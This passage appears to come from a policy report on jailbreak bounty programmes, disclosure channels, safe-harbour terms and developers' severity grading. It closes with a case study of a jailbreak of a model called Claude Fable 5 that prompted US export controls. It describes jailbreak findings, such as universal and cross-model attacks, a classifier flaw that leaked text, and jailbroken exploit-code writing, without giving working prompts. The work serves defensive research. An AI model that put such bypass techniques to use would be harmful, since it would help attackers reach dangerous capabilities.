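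Both of the 2025 bounties also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different jailbreaks. The 2026 terms for GPT-5.5 include no such prize, so a researcher who did this could receive only a discretionary award. Yet a collection of narrow jailbreaks can be as useful to a malicious user as a universal one, because he can use a different jailbreak for each answer he wants.

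The GPT-5.5 bounty also required the attack to work in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app, from the start of a new chat and without triggering moderation. Excluding attacks that trigger moderation makes sense if OpenAI would quickly catch the people using them. But a criminal with a cheap resold account like Trim's may not mind losing it once he has the answers.

Partial payments can encourage testers to submit attacks that answer only some of the questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first bounty on these classifiers, in which participants faced ten questions and earned more as they got the model to answer more of them, up to $15,000. Anthropic's current programme instead pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. However, all its questions are about biology, so participants have no financial reason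 to look for a jailbreak that works only on questions about chemical weapons.

### Who may enter, and for how long

Developers vet the people who enter these bounties partly because those who succeed will receive dangerous information. Anthropic, however, said it made its May 2025 bounty invite-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly.

Vetting tends to favour people with a reputation. For its GPT-5 bounty, OpenAI asked applicants for their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. An open contest can find talented attackers who have no track record and whom a closed bounty would turn away. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on the company's original public platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan now runs challenges for beginners and invites the top performers to join its professional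 testing work.

The time allowed also affects what participants find. Anthropic's public challenge ran for seven days, and all four successful attempts to pass its eight questions came in the last two. If the challenge had lasted five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody had succeeded. Cash prizes may also have contributed to the late successes. Anthropic didn't announce them until the third day, and they may have attracted stronger attackers or persuaded others to keep trying.

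In a short contest, adapting a known technique is safer than developing a new one, because some attacks take much longer than a week to find. In one of the later bounty rounds in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the only universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find. Someone who tests for ten hours a week in the evenings would need ten weeks. OpenAI accepted applications for the GPT-5.5 bounty until 22 June and ended testing on 27 July, so a researcher who applied on the last day had at most five weeks. She was also competing for a prize that only the first successful entrant could win, against people who might have started weeks earlier.

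Both companies now accept reports all year, which gives slow methods a better chance, but the target model still changes. Since 27 July, OpenAI's biology programme has covered only GPT-5.6, so a researcher who was still developing an attack on GPT-5.5 can submit it only if it also works on GPT-5.6.

### Paying for novelty

Testers who earn the same for any success tend to repeat what already works. A developer could try to prevent this by paying more for unusual attacks. The draft paper *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) reports two experiments that tried this approach. The researchers filed their plans in advance and recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, an online panel. Each participant had three chats with a small model made by Mistral and tried to make it write harassing messages.

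Software scored every reply from 0 to 1 for harassment. It also scored novelty by measuring how much a reply differed in meaning from the most similar earlier one. The control group saw only the harassment score, and their bonus depended on it alone. The novelty group saw both scores, and their bonus depended on the two multiplied together.

The April experiment scaled novelty from 0 to 1, so a participant in the novelty group could never earn more than someone in the control group for an equally harassing reply. The July experiment scaled it from 1 to 2, so the participant could never earn less. A reply that scored 0.8 for harassment and came halfway up the novelty scale would have earned 80% of the basic bonus in the control group, 40% in the April novelty group and 120% in the July one.

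In a study by Rehse and colleagues, participants given an incentive for novelty wrote more varied messages and got replies that scored higher for novelty. But they found it harder to get harassing replies, so they did worse on average when the researchers multiplied the novelty and harassment scores. The researchers also compared the full sets of replies afterwards and found no consistent increase in diversity.

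The amount of novel harassment obtained per euro increased in April but not in July. Part of the April increase follows from the pay formula, because the researchers paid the novelty group less for every reply that wasn't completely novel. When they paid extra for novelty instead, the increase disappeared. Based on these results, a developer has little reason to expect that a novelty bonus on top of its existing rewards would pay for itself.

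But these results are weak evidence about expert testers. The participants were members of the public who typically spent a little over half an hour on the task, and getting a small model to write an insult is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak in a well-guarded one. Experts may also need less encouragement to try something new, since developers have usually blocked the familiar attacks. The draft's introduction also gives the number of participants as "over 200", so it isn't clear how many people the analysis covers.

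Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, rather than paying a bonus for novelty. Participants aren't allowed to discuss their jailbreaks outside the programme, so they can't easily tell whether someone has already reported the same one. They may work on a jailbreak for weeks before finding out that it doesn't count. A developer might reduce this problem by giving bounty hunters something like the novelty score in the experiments, which showed participants how close they were to earlier attempts without revealing what those attempts were.

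### What the counts measure

Developers often report bounty results as the number of people, hours and successful attacks. For its first classifier bounty, Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active. They spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and found no universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs. Their central estimate was 4,720, with a range from 3,242 to 7,417, so 3,000 is a cautious figure.

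Anthropic's count of zero universal jailbreaks depends on what it chose to include. It excluded one report that at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, because it traced the attack's success to a mistake in how it had set up the system. The mistake let participants see a little more text after a classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding the report was a reasonable way to judge the classifiers, but a malicious user of a product with the same mistake would still have got the information.

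In the public challenge, Anthropic counted 339 participants, about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats. Its chart shows 339 users passing the first question, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who failed it. If so, the four people who passed all eight questions were a smaller share of those who tried than the figures suggest. Their success doesn't show that the public were better attackers than the invited experts, because the experts in the bounty faced a stricter prototype, which refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic didn't consider it practical to deploy.

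*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports results for four sets of safeguards. In the table, an attack is serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions, and a universal jailbreak if it got them for all eight.

| Safeguards | Queries from participants | Serious attacks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
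| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Anthropic compares the four versions by the number of serious attacks per thousand queries. The final version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single attack. If the final version had been no stronger than the earlier classifiers, participants would have found between three and four serious attacks in 198,000 queries on average, and they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats every query as a separate attempt, but one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea, which lowers the rate without making the safeguards stronger.

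The two-stage version is the clearest evidence that a bounty can miss attacks. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty result was therefore a poor guide to what a better-equipped attacker could do.

Contest results can also change because different people take part. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that contestants in its first competition, in September 2024, broke some models within minutes and could usually break even the best-defended ones within about a day. Models have since become much harder to attack. Fredrikson also said fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the most advanced models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

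Gray Swan relaunched its platform on 20 October 2026 with its largest competition so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection attacks on agents, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. If contestants break fewer models than in 2024, the reason may be stronger safeguards or a shortage of capable attackers. Fredrikson said the platform's online community of about 15,000 people had not shrunk, but many members may never enter a contest. To distinguish between the two explanations, Gray Swan would have to publish how many people seriously attempted each scenario and how long they spent on it.

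## How a report reaches the developers affected

A researcher who wants to report a jailbreak has to find out where to send it, whether the company accepts reports of that kind, and whether it might sue her or close her account for testing its model. If the attack also works on other companies' models, she has to repeat this for each company. Every extra form adds to the reporting time (T in the reporting condition), and doubt about her legal position adds to the loss she expects (L).

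### Finding a channel

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting channels of 264 companies whose products rely heavily on AI. They took the names from lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for nine categories of AI product. They searched bounty platforms, the open web, each company's own site and the standard file in which websites give their security contacts. Their data run to August 2025.

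The researchers found no channel at 96 of the 264 companies (36%), not even an email address for security problems. About a quarter of those 96 published some information about their security, which leaves 27% of the 264 with neither a channel nor any such information. The researchers may have missed some channels, but a finder would probably miss them too.

About 40% of the 264 companies ran a bounty programme, and another 16% accepted reports under published rules without paying. Another 21 companies gave only a contact address. Ten of the bounty programmes were private, so only invited researchers could see what they covered.

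Only 8% of the companies that make the underlying models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of the companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. But many people use a model through another company's product. Someone who gets past the safeguards of a coding app may not know whose model it runs on, and the app's maker may be unable to fix the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that app makers forward such reports to their model suppliers, or name those suppliers and direct researchers to them.

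For FLARE-AI, a free tool for reporting flaws, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems that AI developers, security organisations and public incident databases run or have proposed. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine from AI developers and 14 academics. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels.

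Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight have some process for coordinating with other organisations. Anonymity protects a finder who fears a lawsuit, but she may have to give up credit and payment, and the company can't ask her questions. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they often couldn't tell which of these terms applied.

The forms also range in length from seven fields on OpenAI's bug bounty form to 53 on one run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The experts who file reports wanted short forms, while recipients wanted more detail, such as the exact model version and whether the finder reached it through a website or another company's app. Only two of the 12 forms include a question about whether the finder has already published the flaw, although recipients said they need this to decide what to repair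 first.

### Which flaws companies accept

Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI-specific flaws in their policies. The table shows how often these 48 policies placed each type of flaw in or out of scope, according to Piao and colleagues. Model extraction means copying a model by studying its answers, and hallucination means a model stating something false as fact.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
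|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 27% for jailbreaks is three of the 11 companies that mentioned them, or about 1% of the 264. The true number of companies that would accept a jailbreak report is probably higher, because another 115 had a reporting channel but didn't mention AI. One of them, Cursor, which makes a coding app, has fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention such flaws.

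Companies are most willing to accept reports of flaws that expose their customers' data or their own property. The victims of a jailbreak are often neither the company nor its customers, which may help explain why so few policies cover jailbreaks. When companies gave reasons for excluding AI flaws of any kind, eight said the flaws had no demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably.

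When Google (2023) set its bounty rules for generative AI, it excluded jailbreaks that users carry out in their own sessions and pointed to a separate channel for problems with content. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, published by Google in late 2024, gives three reasons for the exclusion. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to judge. Staff would struggle to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters in a programme that pays only the first finder. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so it may be impossible to fix them all.

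The argument about sessions leaves out people outside the session. A user who obtains instructions for a weapon is the attacker, and his victims may never have used the product. Sorting out duplicates is difficult, but Anthropic also has to do it, since it pays only for novel jailbreaks. Repairs can be worthwhile even if a company doesn't fix every jailbreak. AISI's comparison of two systems released six months apart suggests that safeguards can become much stronger without becoming perfect.

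Google's concern about staff time is more convincing. The company said it often can't tell whether a report is wrong or describes a flaw that appears in about one in a hundred attempts. An employee would have to try the attack about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing such a flaw at least once.

Google kept the exclusion in the new bounty programme for AI flaws that Kotsovinos and Flynn announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, Google doesn't consider a reward programme the right way to deal with content problems. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google still wants to hear about jailbreaks, but through the feedback buttons in its products.

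Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those buttons and could mark an answer as unsafe, but they had nowhere to explain how they had obtained it and received no acknowledgement. A separate form for illegal content carried a warning that Google might take no action. They also dispute Google's claim that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

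Even if Google is right about rewards, it could still give finders a proper way to report attacks. Anthropic pays nothing for reports sent through its channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but finders can use the channel to describe a jailbreak to the people responsible for fixing it.

A separate address for safety problems doesn't guarantee an answer. Barton-Cooper says he sent his October 2025 jailbreak report, with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, to the safety address named in xAI's bounty rules and got only an automated reply. xAI may still have read the email and fixed the flaw without telling him.

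Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, because a written record that a company knew of a danger could later help victims prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this was xAI's reason, and an understaffed safety team could also explain the silence.

### Whether testing is legally safe

Most developers' terms of service forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards. In their 2024 safe-harbour proposal, Longpre and colleagues list OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta among the companies with such terms. A company can therefore close a researcher's account or sue her merely for testing. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research.

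In the United States, a company might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. It is unclear how either would apply to a jailbreak. According to CyberScoop, the Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges under the computer fraud law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

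The 2024 proposal asked developers for a legal safe harbour and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms of service that forbid their work. The company could not be the sole judge of whether someone had acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, offer an appeal when it did, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

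In return, researchers would test only the systems covered, promptly report what they found, avoid harming users, and leave other people's data alone. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period. Both promises would cover any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, so they would apply to jailbreaks as well as ordinary security flaws.

The legal promise gives criminals very little, because it protects only people who can show afterwards that they kept to the rules. Someone who had used a jailbreak to write malware could not. But no company can promise immunity from criminal law, and in some countries merely generating certain material is a crime, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to protect such testing.

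The technical promise is harder to keep safely, because a company can't easily tell a researcher's requests from a criminal's as they come in. An account exempt from suspension would also be worth stealing. Longpre and colleagues propose that universities and non-profits vet researchers and answer for any misuse of the access they grant. They accept that this would achieve little if companies chose only a few partners or shut out their critics. An appeals process exempts no one in advance, but a researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision.

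By March 2024, OpenAI had read a draft of the proposal and widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta protected only research on traditional security flaws, and both kept the final say on what counted as good faith. That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for research on AI safety.

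Safe-harbour clauses have since become common in policies that cover AI. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws had such a clause, compared with 18% of the 120 that didn't mention them. But a clause usually protects only research that the policy invites. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that someone who tests for jailbreaks may have no protection if the policy excludes them.

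The wording of some policies leaves the same doubt. IBM (2025) protects good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a company could argue that a chatbot's dangerous answer is neither. On its disclosure page, OpenAI welcomes hackers who act in good faith, but this isn't a promise not to sue or ban them. The page refers readers to separate bounty rules for the terms.

Google's AI use policy has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, which lets researchers report problems through product feedback. Anthropic makes the clearest promises about publication, but only for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, publish it once the timing is agreed, and report it to other affected companies.

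HackerOne (2026) has written a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt instead of drafting their own. A common text would spare researchers from comparing dozens of policies, but it can protect them only at companies that adopt it. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for its clients, so it benefits if more people test those clients' systems. In its existing safe harbour for security research, HackerOne denies protection to anyone who does research for extortion and advises researchers to ask first when a case is borderline.

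### When an attack works on several companies' models

A finder whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may have to report it to each company separately, and under some NDAs it is unclear whether she is allowed to. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. A company that did so would help its rivals and admit to them that its own safeguards had failed.

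Ordinary software has the same problem when several companies use the same faulty code. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases since 1988 through coordinated disclosure. It accepts a report, privately notifies the companies affected, gives them time to prepare fixes and then publishes an advisory, even if a company has not replied.

CERT/CC has used this procedure for jailbreaks at least once. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT Coordination Center, 2025) describes two attacks that different people had reported. One worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the other worked on seven of those. Almost identical wording worked on all of them. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks minor on their own but thought misuse was more likely because they worked on so many services.

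CERT/CC notified five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 6 March 2025. It notified Meta on 18 March and X, whose site offers the Grok chatbot, on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days to prepare, Meta had 38 and X had 17. The note names Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services but gives no notification date for Microsoft.

CERT/CC published a statement from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and recorded that it had received none from the other six companies. But elsewhere in the same note, it wrote that various companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the attack. Some may have replied informally, but outsiders can't tell from the note which companies made changes.

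DeepSeek's entry could also mislead a reader who looked only at the status. CERT/CC lists the company as "not affected" by one of the jailbreaks, which wrongly suggests that the attack failed on DeepSeek's model. In its statement, DeepSeek calls the problem a traditional jailbreak and promises to keep improving its safeguards. The company was denying that the system's architecture was flawed and that internal information had leaked.

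The case shows that an outside body can alert several competitors to a jailbreak and publish without waiting for all of them to answer. But CERT/CC could not make them reply, and the companies it notified last had much less time to respond before publication.

Developers can also share information directly with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, exchange information about jailbreaks and defences. This avoids sending a working attack to outsiders, but it doesn't help companies that haven't joined. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a report to one member reaches the rest.

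### Sending one report to many recipients

FLARE-AI lets the finder decide who receives a report. She first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool stops the report and directs her to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal.

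For other flaws, her answers determine which further questions appear. She must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The tool turns her answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models she named. She can send the file through the tool to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, or download it and send it herself. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, which she can also ask to coordinate the repair.

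Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher's jailbreak works on seven companies' models and each company's form takes two hours. She would spend 14 hours on forms, but with FLARE-AI she might spend three on one detailed report. Some companies would still ask follow-up questions. The tool also can't make a company accept a report of a jailbreak that its policy excludes, or protect the researcher from a lawsuit.

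Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found before, and the tool's developers fixed the problems they encountered. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Some of the researchers consulted pointed out that easier reporting could overwhelm staff with near-copies of the same jailbreak. They suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings even when the wording differs.

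Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house, independent of any one developer, that would accept jailbreaks all year from people whose identity it had checked and grade the jailbreaks on a common scale. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help the developers share defences. After the embargo, it would help finders publish under their own names, pay them from a fund that developers provide, and release statistics on how quickly each company fixes vulnerabilities.

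This would fix several problems for people who want to report a successful attack. They would need only one channel, and a company could not ignore their report as easily if an outside body was recording its response time. They would also no longer depend on knowing someone at the company. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers, yet he and Barton-Cooper say they have needed personal contacts to get findings to the right team.

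But the clearing house would need the companies' cooperation. Its staff would have to try each attack on all the models to find out which ones it works on, and the terms of service now generally forbid that. Developers would also be paying for a body that publishes unflattering figures about them, and could threaten to withdraw their money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect developers to gain from earlier warnings and fewer embarrassing surprises, but a company that already has a good private channel may see little reason to join.

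### Repairing quickly without spreading the attack

Every organisation that receives a working attack could leak it, through a careless employee or a break-in. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target. FLARE-AI therefore keeps no central store of reports, although each recipient still holds a copy. A clearing house would have to store attacks while it graded them and waited for repairs, so it would need much stronger security than a forwarding tool.

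Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking an attack before developers have fixed the vulnerability. The risk of a leak is about 5% if the report goes to five affected developers, and about 18% if it goes to 20 organisations. If the other 15 organisations can't fix anything, including them adds about 13 percentage points of risk without making anyone safer.

Telling too few developers is also dangerous. If the finder tells only one of the five, the risk of a leak falls to 1%, but the other four remain exposed. If criminals had a 2% chance each week of discovering the same attack themselves, they would have about an 18% chance of finding it over ten weeks, while those four models were still vulnerable. On these invented figures, telling all five at once is safer, unless a leak would do several times as much harm as a discovery that the criminals kept to themselves.

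It is usually sensible to send the full attack promptly to every developer whose model it is known to work on, and only a summary to everyone else. Longpre and colleagues similarly designed FLARE-AI's connections to other systems to give developers full technical details and incident databases only public information. A government body might need the full attack if it has the staff to test fixes, but otherwise it can act on a description of what the attack makes possible.

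It is harder to decide what to send a developer whose model the finder hasn't tested. A summary may not be enough for its staff to check whether the model has the same weakness, but sending them the attack creates another chance for it to leak. A clearing house with permission to test developers' models could check which ones are vulnerable and send the attack only to the companies that need it.

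Secrecy matters much less once an attack is public. Trim's tutorial was already on a criminal forum, so withholding it from other developers would not have kept it from criminals. Secrecy also does little to protect an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, since they can remove its safeguards without a jailbreak.

If the same attack also works on commercial models, their developers still need time to fix them before anyone publishes it. The slowest company can then delay publication, because publishing before it has finished puts people whom its users could harm at risk, while waiting leaves the public unaware of the danger. As a compromise, CERT/CC's 2025 note outlined the two jailbreaks without including a complete working prompt.

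## How developers grade reports and control publication

A developer that receives a report of an attack usually decides by itself how serious the attack is, how soon to fix the flaw, and when the finder may talk about it. The developer is judging its own product, and admitting a serious flaw can be expensive. Claude Fable 5 went off sale in June 2026 after Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one attack was.

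### What a developer gains and loses by acknowledging an attack

A developer that takes a report seriously can fix the flaw before more people exploit it, and there is good evidence that companies do this. OpenAI quickly fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI found, and Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique described in the Fable 5 report.

The developer may also have to pay the finder, but a company with hundreds of millions of users has little reason to misgrade a jailbreak to avoid paying a prize of $50,000 or less.

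Protecting their reputation is a more plausible motive for developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers like to boast of models that withstand outside testers, so they have an incentive to understate the severity of a successful attack. When the government acted against Fable 5, for example, Anthropic pointed out in its defence that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But it is only an inference that this incentive changes the grades. Anthropic has also published unfavourable results, including the four universal jailbreaks that bounty hunters found in its earlier classifiers.

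A written acknowledgement could become evidence in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away from it after a public outcry. Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start.

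OpenAI's testimony suggests that it worries about liability, but nobody has shown that any developer ignored a jailbreak report for this reason. Ignoring a report might not protect a company anyway, because the finder keeps a copy of the email and a jury may think worse of a company that received a warning and did nothing.

A jailbreak can also lead a government to restrict a model. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the Fable 5 order was the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. The government acted on information from Amazon, not an admission by Anthropic, so a developer can't avoid this risk simply by refusing to acknowledge reports.

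### How developers grade severity

Developers grade reported attacks by severity, and the grade determines both the payment and the urgency of the repair. In its biology bounty, Anthropic rewards only jailbreaks that reveal substantial amounts of harmful information "based on our sole criteria and discretion". Its staff score the answers against an internal rubric. A researcher whose jailbreak gets accurate but incomplete answers can't predict the payment, or show afterwards that the company graded the jailbreak wrongly.

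Anthropic may have a good reason not to publish the rubric. A full scoring guide for biology would have to state which details make an answer dangerous, and that could help someone make a weapon. But this doesn't explain why accepted participants, who have signed an NDA and already know the test questions, shouldn't see it.

Companies also grade reports differently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a flaw one developer puts in its top category might barely interest another. In the experience of Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

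Testers gain money and prestige from high grades, so a developer that disputes one isn't necessarily hiding anything. But outsiders can't tell an honest disagreement from a self-serving one when the developer keeps the report, the rubric and its reasons private.

### What the biology bounties forbid testers to say

OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 biology bounty have a single sentence on disclosure: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (OpenAI). Completions are the model's answers. OpenAI used the same sentence in the bounty it announced in July 2025 and still requires an NDA in the continuing programme.

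The word "communications" covers disputes over a grade, so a researcher who thinks OpenAI has wrongly rejected her jailbreak can't publish the company's explanation or her reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found Hacker News users complaining that participants have no recourse if a jailbreak is wrongly rejected.

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They may not reveal any jailbreak outside the programme, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. They must also keep quiet about the test questions, the classifiers, the models and the other participants. Anthropic may store, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. It can therefore announce that hundreds of people failed to break its safeguards without allowing a participant who succeeded to say so.

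Anthropic has different disclosure rules for other kinds of flaw. For ordinary security flaws in its systems, it says it supports "researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover", but they must first wait for its written confirmation. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it follows a 90-day disclosure deadline, which new timelines will replace in January 2027. The biology bounty sets no such deadline for flaws in Anthropic's own systems.

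Developers' partners may also ask for secrecy. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models for defensive security work. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the partners had wanted confidentiality. In May 2026 Anthropic loosened the terms so that partners could share important findings outside the programme. Those findings were software flaws, not jailbreaks, but the change shows that a company can relax confidentiality when it gets in the way of repairs.

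### Secrecy before and after the repair

There is a strong case for keeping a working attack secret until the developer has repaired the flaw, because anyone who reads a published jailbreak can try it at once. When an ordinary software flaw is published, users can switch the software off until a fix arrives, but the people an attacker might harm with a jailbroken model cannot switch the model off.

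Anthropic made a related argument in May 2025, when it assessed its protections against misuse for weapons. It judged that the most important threat was a publicly available, highly effective universal jailbreak that people could use to get continuing guidance. An attack known only to one researcher and the developer is much less dangerous than the same attack posted on social media.

The case for withholding a jailbreak is weaker after the developer has fixed it. In the same assessment, Anthropic said it had effective remedies for all the potentially effective jailbreaks that its bounty and other red-teaming had found. If so, people could no longer use those jailbreaks against that model, even if they were published. Publication could still help someone attack another company's model or find a variation that the fix doesn't stop. A transcript of the model's answers may also stay dangerous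 indefinitely.

These risks are good reasons to withhold the exact prompt and the harmful answers, but not to hide that the attack existed, who found it, what kind of help it unlocked or how long the repair took. Customers and regulators could use those facts to judge the safeguards, and a criminal would learn little from them.

Indefinite secrecy also removes a reason to repair a flaw quickly, because the developer doesn't face the deadline it would have if the finder were going to publish in, say, two months. Outsiders also can't check whether the repair works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the NDAs prevent a finder from telling governments about the flaw.

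Some people stay out of programs that require an NDA. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially with no certainty of payment. Other people publish their findings without warning the company, which can cause the exposure the NDA was meant to prevent.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

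On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Glasswing partners could use it.

Amazon's researchers then got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House on Thursday 11 June, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays Politico's reporting. Fortune (2026) reports that he spoke by phone to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it.

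Other companies apparently also complained. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* puts the number at six. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. That is consistent with the reports of other complaints if the other executives passed on general worries, but CNAS writes that researchers at several companies had reportedly jailbroken the model.

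Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. The officials say they spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he said, as quoted by The Next Web (2026).

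In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic gives a different account. The source says the government telephoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and provided no details. The two accounts may be compatible. Amodei had argued to officials that the flaw was limited, so he evidently knew what kind of flaw worried them, but he may not have known that they considered it a national security threat.

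Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 p.m. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic published its assessment of the attack the same day. The company described a narrow technique that had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It didn't mention that Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them. Yet people familiar with Amazon's concerns said such code was the main problem, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

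Anthropic acknowledged the code on 30 June, when it argued that other models could write it too. Perhaps the company had too little time on the first day, but anyone who relied on its initial grade would have missed the most worrying part of Amazon's report.

Moussouris saw a copy of Amazon's findings and largely agreed with Anthropic. She said the prompts were for defensive security work and the issue did not involve mass exploitation of the model. But Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same technique. It did not report what led them to suspect this. Anthropic disputed the claim and said nobody at the White House had raised it in their conversations.

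Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

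The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests in everyday coding. Anthropic accepted this to stop something it considered routine defensive work. In September, it released Fable 5.1, which it allows to find software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. Government pressure explains the June repair better than Anthropic's severity grade does.

### A common scale for cyber jailbreaks

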